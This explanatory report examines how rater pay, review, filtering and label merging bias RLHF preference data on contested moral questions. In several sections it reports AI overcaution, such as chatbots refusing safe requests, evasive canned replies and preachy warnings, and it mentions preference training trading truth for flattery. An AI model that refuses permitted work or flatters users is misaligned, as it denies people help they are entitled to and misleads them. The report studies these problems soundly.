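The experiment measured accuracy, so it is weak evidence about contested items. The two winners have similar effects when there is a right answer but opposite effects when there isn't. On a factual question, a careful worker's best guess at what other careful workers will say is usually the correct answer. On the stolen money question, her best guess is the majority's opinion, and a penalty for disagreement discourages her from reporting anything else. The truth serum is designed to reward her for reporting her own view even if she expects to be in the minority. A client relying only on the accuracy results could choose either scheme without seeing this difference.

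### How a bonus can reward an honest minority

Peer prediction schemes pay raters by comparing their answers with one another's instead of with a gold answer. They rely on people treating their own reaction as evidence of how others will react. Suppose that on dilemmas like the stolen money, 30 per cent of raters usually side with the owner and choose Reply A, and that everyone knows this. A rater who chooses A will reasonably suspect that A is more popular than usual on this item and might estimate its share at 44 per cent, while a rater who chooses B might estimate it at 24 per cent.

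Under a simple agreement bonus, each rater gets $1 if she matches another rater picked at random. The rater who prefers A expects a 44 per cent chance of a match if she answers honestly and a 56 per cent chance if she says B, so she expects to earn more by lying.

One variant, the peer truth serum, divides the $1 by the usual share of raters who give that answer, so a match on the rarer answer, A, pays $3.33 and a match on B pays $1.43. The table shows each rater's expected earnings per task if everyone else is honest.

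| Bonus | Rater's real preference | If she answers A | If she answers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for any match | A | $0.44 | $0.56 |
| $1 for any match | B | $0.24 | $0.76 |
| Peer truth serum | A | $1.47 | $0.80 |
| Peer truth serum | B | $0.80 | $1.09 |

With the second bonus, both raters earn most by telling the truth. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports experiments in which this kind of bonus raised accuracy by up to 80 per cent and corrected biases that workers shared, which combining several answers can't do. These gains in accuracy are good evidence that people respond to the bonus, but weaker evidence that it brings out sincere moral dissent.

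The result depends on each of its assumptions. If the rater who prefers A ignores her own view as a clue and puts A's share at the usual 30 per cent, she expects to earn $1 from either answer, so the payment gives her no reason to be honest. This could easily happen with familiar controversies, where people already know roughly how opinion divides. Raters could also agree to answer A every time and collect $3.33 each.

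The usual share also has to be accurate. If the vendor calculates it from labels that reviewers have already changed, A might appear to have 5 per cent support instead of 30, and a match on A would pay $20. A rater who really prefers B would then expect $4.80 for saying A and $0.80 for saying B, so the bonus would reward raters in the majority for giving the minority's answer instead of their own. This is another reason to keep the answers raters gave before any review.

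The Bayesian truth serum avoids the need for a known share by asking each rater two questions: which reply she prefers, and what percentage of raters will choose each. The main part of her score is

ln(actual share choosing her answer ÷ average predicted share for that answer)

where the average is a geometric mean. A further part rewards accurate predictions. If raters typically predicted that 20 per cent would choose A and 30 per cent did, everyone who chose A scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.41, and everyone who chose B scores ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80), or about −0.13. Answers that turn out to be more common than people expected do well, including minority answers. Since people who hold a view tend to expect more company than others think they have, each rater should expect her real opinion to be the one that others underestimate.

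In theory this makes honest answers the best strategy, provided that everyone else is honest, that raters start from the same background beliefs and differ only in their own reaction, and that there are many raters. The last condition is a practical obstacle, because with three raters on an item the "actual share" can only be zero, a third, two thirds or one. Shared background beliefs are the more serious problem for moral questions, because a devout rater and a secular one may have different ideas of what most people think before either has read the dilemma. The rule is also hard to explain, and raters who don't understand it may guess what the client wants instead.

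Neither scheme is strong enough to offset a threat of removal. In the table, honesty is worth an extra 67 cents to the rater who prefers A. If dissenting also costs her $12 in expected future earnings, the vendor would have to make the bonus 18 times as large, and pay $60 for each match on A, to cancel out the pressure from its own review process. It would be far cheaper to stop counting disagreement against her. Peer prediction suits a client that has already done that and still worries that raters are too lazy or too polite to say what they think.

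### Whether strain changes what raters prefer

Besides affecting whether a rater reports her own view, working conditions might change the view itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that long spells of stressful or distressing work shift what raters like in a reply. They expect strained raters to favour replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user without conditions, and put off any advice. They say they have no direct evidence that this has happened to raters who compare chatbot replies, and most of the evidence of strain they cite comes from content moderation.

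If strain changes how raters judge replies, the change could matter for the trained model. If a fraction f of labels come from strained raters, and strain moves the chance of preferring one reply by δ, the overall share of labels favouring that reply moves by f × δ. With 20 per cent of labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the gap between the replies' fitted scores goes from zero to about 0.12. Training can then magnify the effect. In an idealised model, the odds that the chatbot gives the favoured reply over the other grow by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. The odds rise by 13 per cent when λ is 1 and more than triple when λ is 0.1. All these values are illustrative.

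Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the shift is in one direction and doesn't average out. Checking agreement doesn't help much either, since raters who work for one vendor under the same targets may shift together and still agree. Shared conditions also make the shift harder to detect. If raters work in groups of 200, with even a mild correlation of 0.1 between answers within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

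Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation grows with the amount of distressing material she has seen, but only vendors and their clients have the records to test that. The other four concern finished models. One, for example, is that the validating style will be strongest on prompts about loss or loneliness and near normal on neutral questions. These four are easier to check but prove less, because a developer that wanted its chatbot to comfort lonely users would produce much the same pattern. A positive result on any of them would not rule out deliberate design, which the paper lists as an alternative explanation.

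Whether strain alters annotators' preferences is worth testing because the answer would change the remedy. If it does, protecting dissenters from removal won't recover the judgments they would have made when rested, and neither will asking for their honest opinion, because strain will have shaped that too. Shorter sessions, breaks, and not giving dilemmas to people who have just spent hours on violent material would help more.

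A vendor could settle the simpler question about timers with an experiment. It would randomly assign raters to two groups and give both the same contested items. One group would have a three-minute limit, while the other would have no limit and be paid in full for the extra time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in dissent from 30 per cent to 15 per cent, the vendor would need about 120 independent answers from each group. Detecting a three-point shift, like the one in the example of strain, would take about 4,400 from each, and more if raters who work together give similar answers.

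## Checking whether the labels favour cautious and easily checked answers

A rater who fears an override can protect herself by choosing a cautious answer, even if it isn't the expected one. Suppose the client's model also produces a Reply C to the stolen money question, which mentions that loyalty and honesty both matter, warns that the law on reporting theft varies from place to place, and suggests talking to someone the user trusts. A reviewer who sides with the owner might override a choice of B, and one who sides with the friend might override a choice of A, but neither has much reason to object to C. Reply C is also easy to check, because anyone can see in a few seconds that it covers both sides and includes a warning, whereas deciding whether the friend deserves a month's grace takes thought.

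If many raters choose replies like C, the chatbot learns to avoid moral positions, and both camps' views disappear from the data. Raters might choose C because the guidelines require caution, because pay and review make caution safe, or because they like balanced replies. A client could fix the guidelines or the pay rules, but if raters sincerely prefer balanced replies, it would have to accept that as part of what people think. Researchers have studied guidelines and raters' preferences, though seldom on moral questions, and have hardly studied pay.

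### When labels rewarded evasion

Anthropic's early assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could give canned replies for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

They think the instructions were probably to blame. Anthropic had asked workers only to choose the more harmless reply, and a reply that does nothing is unlikely to do harm. By that standard C beats A and B, whatever the rater thinks about loyalty. A footnote gives another possible cause, that workers had to pick the more harmful reply at each step. Workers who only mark the worse reply never have to judge whether a canned refusal is any good.

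For later comparisons, Anthropic told workers to prefer a nuanced and open reply over an evasive one if both were similarly harmless. The assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless had previously scored far higher on harmlessness than one trained only to be helpful. Its lead shrank sharply under the new instructions, and Bai and colleagues believe this was because workers now marked down evasive replies. This is the best available evidence that guidelines matter, but it doesn't isolate their effect. Anthropic had used workers from Upwork and Mechanical Turk for the earlier data and used Surge's workers for the new comparisons, and their pay may have been different too.

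OpenAI had a similar problem with raters who had detailed guidelines and several months' practice. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the raters collected four replies to each request and scored them from 1 to 7. The first chatbot trained on these labels refused every safe request in the evaluation.

The chatbot could have become overcautious even if the raters didn't favour refusals. For requests the chatbot should answer, only a third of the data included a refusal with a low score. As a result, refusals marked as good outnumbered those marked as bad by three to one across the safety data, and the reward model learned that refusing was usually right. This happened even though the safety labels made up only 1 per cent of its training data. OpenAI had asked raters to collect varied replies but hadn't told them how often to include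 a refusal of a safe request. An auditor who finds an overcautious chatbot should therefore count the refusals among the high-scored and low-scored replies before blaming the raters' judgment.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by adding bad refusals from a prepared list. The retrained chatbot still refused 15.3 per cent of the requests that evaluators thought it should answer, compared with 1.9 per cent for a chatbot trained without the safety labels. But none of its replies contained forbidden content, while 6.4 per cent of the other chatbot's did. The raters' guidelines covered which requests to answer as well as which to refuse, so a blanket demand for caution probably doesn't explain the remaining refusals. The experiment can't show whether those refusals came from the raters' habits, their incentives or what was left of the imbalance.

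Mu and colleagues also report that, when requests concerned self-harm, some raters favoured replies with the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. A rater can see at a glance that a reply includes a phone number, but has to think about where the user might live to judge whether it would help.

### When people prefer a direct answer

Other studies found that people dislike evasion. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of paid workers mark replies for specific errors and another score their overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request was associated with a larger drop in the overall score than any other error, including getting facts wrong. Refusals were also easy to spot. When several workers checked the same replies, their agreement (corrected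 for chance) was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors.

The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models answer confidently or cautiously. People tended to rate replies higher when they sounded more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Workers also missed more factual errors in assertive replies, judging by a sample the researchers had checked themselves. The correlation doesn't prove that people reward confidence for its own sake, since a good answer may simply sound more confident. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 per cent, so many cautious replies were less useful.

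The workers who scored quality had no guidelines on what to value, so their scores are evidence of their own taste. But they were judging news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, not moral questions. Hosking and colleagues also recruited only people with a 100 per cent approval rating from earlier jobs, who may have learned what clients like.

Existing preference data show the same tendency, though less strongly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found expressions of uncertainty in 5.02 per cent of the replies raters rejected and 4.47 per cent of those they chose. Raters also preferred plain statements to emphatic ones, so they seem to dislike doubt more than they like certainty. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen replies were slightly longer and warmer in tone, and that refusals did little to distinguish chosen replies from rejected ones. Both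 studies used finished labels, so neither can show whether raters were following guidelines, avoiding trouble or expressing a preference.

These findings are compatible with Anthropic's, because a reply can sound confident and still be overcautious. In an example from Hosking and colleagues, Llama 2 was asked for a sloe gin recipe. It gave none, and warned that making the drink at home might be illegal and that some recipes might contain toxic ingredients. Yet people rated Llama 2's replies as more assertive than other models' replies of the same quality. Preachy replies are often both assertive and unhelpful, so a client that only tracks words of doubt will miss them.

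Annotation guidelines and pay do not influence how users react to refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared conversations in which the same chatbot received nearly identical risky requests and refused only some of them. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough estimates, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Kireyev also cites Pasch (2025), which analysed about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' replies. In that analysis, refusing on ethical grounds cut a reply's chance of winning from 36 to 8 per cent.

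These users had asked the questions themselves, so they had more reason than a rater to be annoyed by a refusal. But they also reacted to how the chatbot refused. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial answers drew the least negative. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22 per cent of the variation in whether people thought a reply was ethically appropriate, while the user's intent explained almost none. If raters judge similarly, an "unethical" label may mostly reflect a reply's bluntness.

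### Why a varied pool can favour balance

Reply C isn't a refusal, and people react to balance differently. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans for their own views on four of 20 political issues and had them rate one AI reply on each. Some replies argued for one side. Others gave each side a short paragraph and closed by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was:

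| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, people most liked replies that agreed with them. This fits the finding by Sharma and colleagues (2023), cited by Hosking and colleagues, that training on preferences can sacrifice truth for flattery. But the balanced reply lost little approval, and when participants rated fairness instead of approval, balance lowered its score by at most 2 per cent. A client could therefore make hedged answers look more popular just by asking raters about fairness.

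The table also shows how labels can favour a hedged answer that neither side likes best. In a pool split evenly between the two sides, each one-sided reply averages 0.61 and the balanced one 0.685. The balanced reply stays ahead until about 78 per cent of the pool is on one side. With a 70 to 30 split, it averages 0.69 against 0.67 for the majority's favourite. If gold questions then cut the minority to 8 per cent, as in the earlier quiz example, the majority's favourite averages 0.73 against 0.69 for the balanced reply. The chatbot would become more direct, and a client might take that for an improvement even though the only cause was the loss of raters who disagreed.

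That calculation uses average ratings, which record more about how strongly each side felt than a simple choice between two replies would. Balanced replies also lost approval on some issues. When a balanced reply replaced one that took their side, conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent on abortion and liberals' fell by 14 per cent on police funding. One participant objected to a balanced reply about school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin".

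The participants were paid, but they gave their own opinions and had no client's policy to apply. The study by Stray and colleagues therefore comes closer than the others to isolating what people like in a reply on a contested question. It is unknown whether the participants would choose the same replies if a reviewer were checking their choices.

### What developers' published rules ask for

Developers' published rules now discourage evasive and preachy replies, but they differ on what a good refusal looks like. In 2022, Anthropic aimed for an assistant that would always engage and explain its objections. The model's revised answer to a request to hack a neighbour's wifi calls it an invasion of privacy, strongly advises against it and warns of legal trouble. OpenAI's 2024 rules, an example policy rather than the one used in its products, called for a brief apology and a statement that the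 chatbot can't help, and treated criticism of the user's request or values as a fault. A rater trained on OpenAI's rules might well mark Anthropic's reply as judgmental, while one following Anthropic's might find a refusal written to OpenAI's rules evasive.

Anthropic's new assistant hardly ever evaded a question, but too much training made it preachy. It became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some of the written principles to discourage accusatory replies, which seemed to help.

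AI companies now face pressure to make their models politically balanced. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and Stray and colleagues list neutrality tests by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, though the methods are largely private. A rater who chooses a balanced reply to a political question may therefore be following the client's current policy, while choosing a balanced reply about a friend's theft could go against it.

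A client should also check when it collected its labels. Bai and colleagues had changed their instructions to raters, but their preference data predated the change, and they think it still taught their reward models to favour evasion. Asking new raters for candour won't correct old labels that the client still uses for training.

### What nobody has tested about pay

No published experiment seems to have varied raters' pay or time limits and measured whether they then prefer hedged moral answers, although one may exist outside the machine-learning literature. The closest experiment is *Bias in the Loop* (2025), in which people corrected AI-generated annotations of tables. It tested a hypothesis about performance pay, but it measured accuracy, and its results were somewhat ambiguous. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) reviews research on pay and timing. It reports that strict time limits lower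 performance and that long sessions without breaks make answers more variable, but doesn't cover whether raters become more cautious.

The direction of any effect is hard to guess. Raters who are paid only for accepted work should favour Reply C, because reviewers have little reason to reject it. But a balanced reply often takes longer to read than a confident one, so a rater with three minutes may prefer a more direct one. Strain could also lead raters to prefer replies that comfort the user, if Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right.

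### Measuring a preference for hedging

A client can check for itself whether the labels favour cautious answers, but it first needs a way to spot hedged ones. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts words such as "might", "perhaps" and "unclear". This is easy to do, but it flags "you should probably tell the owner", which takes a position, and misses "loyalty matters and so does honesty, and only you can decide", which doesn't.

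*Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) counts a reply as hedged if it gives an opposing view equal weight, plays it down or only hints at it, but not if it firmly rejects that view. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a scale from 1, for a direct argument with no caveats, to 5, for a reply so balanced that it commits to nothing. The client should use a scheme like these for moral dilemmas, and code refusals, warnings and balance separately because people react to them very differently.

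Next, the client collects pairs of replies to contested items in which one reply hedges and the other takes a position. It shows them in random order and lets raters answer "no preference". Suppose raters state a preference on 400 pairs and choose the hedged reply in 240 of them, or 60 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 55 to 65 per cent, so the raters as a whole favour hedged replies.

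That result could still be due to length. Suppose the hedged reply was longer in 300 pairs and won 195 of those (65 per cent), but won only 45 of the 100 pairs in which it was shorter. Giving long and short hedged replies equal weight lowers the figure to 55 per cent, with an interval of about 49 to 61, so the raters may have no preference either way. A better test is to edit one reply into a hedged and a direct version of the same length before anyone rates them.

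To find the cause, the client randomly assigns raters to groups that differ in only one respect and gives every group the same mixture of pairs. In this invented example, the 400 pairs come from the first two groups, and the client adds a third to test the guidelines.

| Instruction | Pay | Hedged reply wins | Difference from first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which reply gives better advice?" | Hourly, with no penalty for disagreeing | 108 of 200 (54%) | |
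| "Which reply gives better advice?" | Per accepted task | 132 of 200 (66%) | 12 points (about 2 to 22) |
| "Which reply is more harmless?" | Hourly, with no penalty for disagreeing | 128 of 200 (64%) | 10 points (about 0 to 20) |

The first group comes closest to showing raters' own preferences. Its interval runs from about 47 to 61 per cent, so these raters may not prefer hedged answers. Paying by the task probably makes raters more cautious, but the effect could be anywhere from trivial to very large. The evidence about the instruction is weaker still. Length can't explain the gaps between groups because all of them judged similar pairs. To estimate the effect of pay to within 5 percentage points, a client would need about 730 pairs in each group.

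All of these intervals assume that the answers are independent. If ten raters in each group judged 20 pairs apiece, and answers from the same rater had a correlation of 0.1, the interval for the effect of pay would run from about −4 to 28 points, which includes zero. Recruiting more raters and giving each fewer pairs would narrow the interval more cheaply than giving the same raters more pairs.

A fourth group, paid per task with guaranteed acceptance, would help separate the effect of possible rejection from the effect of being paid for speed. The client should also mix in clear items, such as the version of the dilemma in which one reply offers tips on hiding the theft. These questions are easy, so a rater who prefers a reply that weighs the pros and cons of hiding the theft to one that plainly advises against it is not just being careful. If such choices are more common among raters paid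 per accepted task, the client has good reason to suspect that its pay rules reward evasion.

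## Removing raters and merging labels after collection

After review, a vendor's file still holds several answers to each item, and some of them conflict. Without consulting any rater, the vendor or client can delete the work of raters who look unreliable, then merge the remaining answers on each item into one label. Software usually does both across the whole dataset, so one setting can determine whether thousands of dissenting answers are kept.

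### Scoring raters by their answers alone

Statistical filters compare raters with one another, so they don't need gold answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common ones in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. Each filter gives every rater a reliability score, and the client decides how many of the lowest-scoring raters to remove.

The simplest filter uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as Fleiss' kappa does but compares two raters at a time:

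kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The software calculates kappa between a rater and each of her colleagues, then averages the results.

Suppose 100 careful raters answer the same 20 questions, each with two possible answers, A and B. Eight questions are clear and 12 are contested. The same 80 raters agree on every contested question, and the other 20 give the opposite answer. The majority's answers are half A and half B, so chance agreement with any other rater is 50 per cent. Two dissenters agree on everything and have a kappa of 1. A dissenter and a majority rater agree only on the 8 clear questions, so their kappa is (0.40 − 0.50) / 0.50, or −0.2. A spammer who answers B to every question has a kappa of 0 with everyone.

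The average scores are 0.75 for a majority rater, 0.03 for a dissenter and 0 for the spammer. If the client removes only the lowest scorer, it removes the spammer, but removing the lowest 21 also removes all 20 dissenters, none of whom made a mistake.

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) assumes that every item has a true answer and that a rater either gives it or spams. When she spams, she follows a personal habit, such as always clicking "No". A rater's competence is the probability that she isn't spamming. Using only the labels, the software finds the combination of true answers, competences and habits that explains them best. In the example, it would take the majority's answer to each contested item as the true one. A dissenter would then match 8 of 20 answers, fewer than expected from tossing a coin, and her estimated competence would be close to zero, like the spammer's.

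CrowdTruth's developers wanted to keep disagreement between raters. In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) argue that when raters disagree, the item itself is often ambiguous. CrowdTruth therefore scores the items as well as the raters. A rater's score is the product of two figures: how closely she matches individual raters, and how closely she matches everyone else's combined answers. Disagreeing on an unclear item lowers her score less, and agreeing with a high-scoring rater raises it more. Because each score depends on the others, the software recalculates them until they stabilize.

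Dumitrache and colleagues marked raters as spammers if their scores fell outside the task's standard deviation, and checked a sample by hand. They say they meant to find people "in constant disagreement", not to penalise anyone who departs from the majority. That distinction works for the medical sentences, tweets, news reports and sounds they tested, because few people would have an unusual view of every item. But someone with unusual values may well disagree constantly on a job made up mostly of moral dilemmas.

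### How many raters a filter can safely remove

To test the filters, Fleisig and colleagues needed datasets whose makers had identified spammers by other means and kept the spammers' answers. They could use two of the 22 they considered. In DICES-350, which covers AI safety, 123 people rated the same 350 items on a three-point scale, and the makers marked 19 of the raters as spammers. In the other dataset, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their experience of the work on a seven-point scale, and the researchers marked 40 as spammers. The makers of both datasets used several signals to identify spammers, including attention checks.

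Fleisig and colleagues measured how many raters each filter correctly classified as spammers or genuine. A filter that removes nobody is right about 85 per cent of the time on DICES-350 and 81 per cent on the survey, because most raters are genuine. Removing a spammer raises that figure by as much as removing a genuine rater lowers it, so a filter beats doing nothing only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. On the survey, no filter beat doing nothing at any setting. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE beat it when they removed fewer than 10 per cent of raters, and did best at 2 to 4 per cent.

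Heavier filtering also distorted the labels. The researchers measured the error as the gap between each item's average label and the average among genuine raters only. On the survey, the error stayed about the same until the filters had removed 5 per cent of raters, then grew. On DICES-350, it grew fastest under CrowdTruth, which also narrowed the spread of answers most, although it aims to preserve disagreement. CrowdTruth's weighting may be part of the reason, because it gives raters who agree with the group more influence over everyone else's score.

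Fleisig and colleagues conclude that a client should remove fewer than 5 per cent of raters by these methods. That is about 6 people in DICES-350 and 10 in the survey, so even a filter that removed only spammers would leave at least 13 of the 19 marked spammers in DICES-350 and 30 of the 40 in the survey. Removing more raters doesn't solve the problem, because most of the spammers' answers looked like everyone else's.

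The few spammers who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, whereas kappa and CrowdTruth work best against people who answer at random. To confirm this, the researchers added artificial spammers to the data. All three filters were good at finding the ones who answered randomly. Kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets to find those who always gave the dataset's most common answer. MACE caught them all on DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer. Someone who always clicks that answer agrees with many colleagues, so they can score higher than a person who reads every question and holds a minority view.

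The 5 per cent rule is sound as a default, because ignoring it harms dissenters. But it rests on only two datasets, and some of the raters marked as spammers may have been honest people who failed an attention check. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding other evidence, such as time spent, test questions with unambiguous answers, or a rater's past acceptance rate. Past acceptance rate is the riskiest of these for moral work, because a rater whose judgments reviewers often overrode will have a low rate.

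### Raters who disagree with themselves

A client could instead check whether a rater's own answers are consistent, which seems fairer because a dissenter with steady views should pass. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend checks of this kind in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that some apparent disagreement comes from raters who have no view, who form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out, or who misread the task. Only the remaining answers reflect views that the raters would give again.

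Ghafouri and colleagues draw their examples partly from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. Using their own judgment, they classified 25 as having no preference behind them, 14 as preferences built on the spot, 4 as measurement errors and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. On questions about values, most of the cases were preferences built on the spot, which they regard as weak evidence and think clients should collect more carefully. They recommend excluding or downweighting only answers with no preference behind them, so a client that deletes every wavering answer to a moral question goes further than they advise.

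They then examined judgments of harm, using data that Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had gathered for *PluriHarms*. In that study, 100 people recruited through Prolific each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within a theme / variance expected in random sets of her ratings

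A value near 1 means a rater's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The less consistent half of the raters judged the prompts 13.19 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half.

To see how this affects merged labels, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority verdict on whether its harm exceeded 50. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters flips the verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The effect of filtering alone is probably nearer 11.3 per cent. In their appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts changed when all five raters came from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when all five came from the less consistent half. They seem to have added the two to get the published figure, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 per cent.

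The ratio also probably does not measure only inconsistency. Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, and chose mostly middling ones for the study. Two prompts on the same theme can therefore deserve very different ratings. Suppose one rater gives 20 to a question about which objects appear in research on self-harm and 90 to a request for a method, while another gives 90 to both because they mention self-harm. The first rater has paid closer attention, but her ratings vary more within the theme. The ratio may therefore favour people who judge by topic. These people may also be stricter, which would explain part of the 13-point gap.

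Ghafouri and colleagues' comparison of prompts with the same meaning is better evidence that individual raters score inconsistently. One rater scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Across three such pairs of prompts, 16.7 per cent of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. The sample is small, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

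Removing inconsistent raters could make the labels noticeably stricter while leaving the mix of ages, incomes and politics about the same, so the change would be hard to spot in a vendor's demographic records. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones, but such traits explained only about 2 per cent of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the same kinds of traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent.

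Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain these raters' inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on wording and content. Inconsistency also varied more than four times as much between themes as between raters, which is a reason not to remove all of a rater's answers. A rater who is inconsistent about privacy may be consistent about self-harm, and removing her discards both sets of judgments. Giving less weight to only her privacy answers would discard less information.

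They haven't tested whether filtering or reweighting produces a better reward model, which they call an open question. The gap also doesn't show that the lenient ratings were wrong. Until someone tests these methods, a client that filters for consistency should compare the average harm rating before and after, because filtering may change its safety policy as well as clean its data.

### What merging does to a minority

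A dissenter can lose her influence when the vendor merges answers by majority vote, even if no filter removes her. Suppose 30 per cent of raters prefer Reply A to the stolen money question, and the vendor picks three raters at random. Reply A wins 21.6 per cent of the time, either because all three choose it (0.3³, or 2.7 per cent) or because exactly two do (3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or 18.9 per cent). With five raters it wins 16.3 per cent of the time, and with 25 raters less than 2 per cent. Adding raters makes the majority more reliable on factual items, but on contested items it makes the minority's answer more likely to disappear.

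The vendor may also discard some answers before merging the rest. If a question has only two possible answers, keeping the three of five raters who agree most always produces perfect agreement, even if all five answer at random, because at least three must give the same answer. The resulting label is the majority's answer. Alternatively, the vendor may keep an item only if all its raters agree, which deletes most contested items.

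The table applies these rules to many dilemmas on which opinion splits 70 to 30. The last column shows the gap a reward model would learn from the resulting labels between the two replies' scores, calculated with the formula from the start of this report.

| Rule | Items kept | Labels for the minority's answer | Gap in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every answer | 100% | 30% | 0.85 |
| Majority of three | 100% | 21.6% | 1.29 |
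| Majority of five | 100% | 16.3% | 1.64 |
| Three most agreeing of five | 100% | 16.3% | 1.64 |
| Only items on which all three agree | 37% | 7.3% | 2.54 |

Earlier steps add to this loss. If gold questions had already cut the minority to 8 per cent of the pool, as in the earlier quiz example, a majority vote among three raters would produce the minority's answer on only 1.8 per cent of items.

Researchers often don't report how they merged their labels. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 language-technology papers that used people to evaluate generated text. Among papers that reported how many raters they used, three was the most common number. Only about 30 per cent described how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote, and 6 per cent reported filtering their data. The papers concerned evaluation rather than training data for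 commercial chatbots, but there is little reason to expect companies to publish more.

### Keeping the raters who agree

The chip maker NVIDIA has published an unusually full account of how it merged raters' scores. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of replies. To build it, NVIDIA hired roughly 1,000 raters in the United States through Scale AI, who scored each reply from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness.

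Three raters scored each reply at first. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more raters joined, and NVIDIA kept only the three in closest agreement. Scale then had at least two people review each annotation, and removed the work of raters whom it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, NVIDIA dropped any pair for which the remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points, about 10 per cent of the samples. In all, about half of the annotations were left out of the finished dataset.

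Suppose three raters give Reply B scores of 4, 3 and 0, because the third thinks that shielding a thief is wrong. Two more raters give it 4 and 1. The five scores average 2.4, which suggests a mixed reception. But the dataset keeps only the three closest scores, 4, 4 and 3, which average 3.67, and a reward model learns that people liked the reply.

Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a form of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily, rose from 0.465 in the first batch to 0.706 after these improvements, and to 0.791 after NVIDIA dropped the disputed pairs. NVIDIA and Scale also clarified the guidelines along the way, which probably resolved some confusion. But choosing the three closest scores raises agreement even if no rater changes their mind, and the published figures don't separate this effect from that of the clearer guidelines.

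Wang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in ratings can come from individual preferences, but they defend the filtering because noisy labels can confuse a reward model. Their results give this some support. NVIDIA's largest reward model scored 92 per cent on RewardBench, a public test, the highest of any model then listed. But RewardBench checks whether a reward model scores the preferred reply above the rejected one, so each item has a single expected answer, and a model that had lost every minority opinion could still do well.

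HelpSteer2's rules probably do little damage to the moral judgments in most of the dataset, because its prompts come mainly from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The same rules would do far more damage to a set of moral dilemmas.

Dropping items on which raters disagree can also be reasonable when they are applying a stated criterion. For the benchmark in *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students compared pairs of outputs, including text, images and video, against written criteria. The researchers discarded 15 per cent of the items because the students' preferences conflicted. With a stated criterion, conflict often means that the criterion was badly written. When raters give their own opinions, the same rule removes questions on which people disagree. For example, a job might contain half clear items, which each rater gets right 95 per cent of the time, and half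 dilemmas, on which opinion splits 70 to 30. With three raters per item, keeping only unanimous items would cut the dilemmas from half the data to about 30 per cent.

### How reward models treat split items

A client can avoid merging by training its reward model on every rater's answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this preserves disagreement. They obtained the individual labels for HelpSteer2, including the disputed pairs that NVIDIA had dropped, and for MultiPref, a dataset with four raters for each pair of replies. They called a pair split if raters preferred different replies and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

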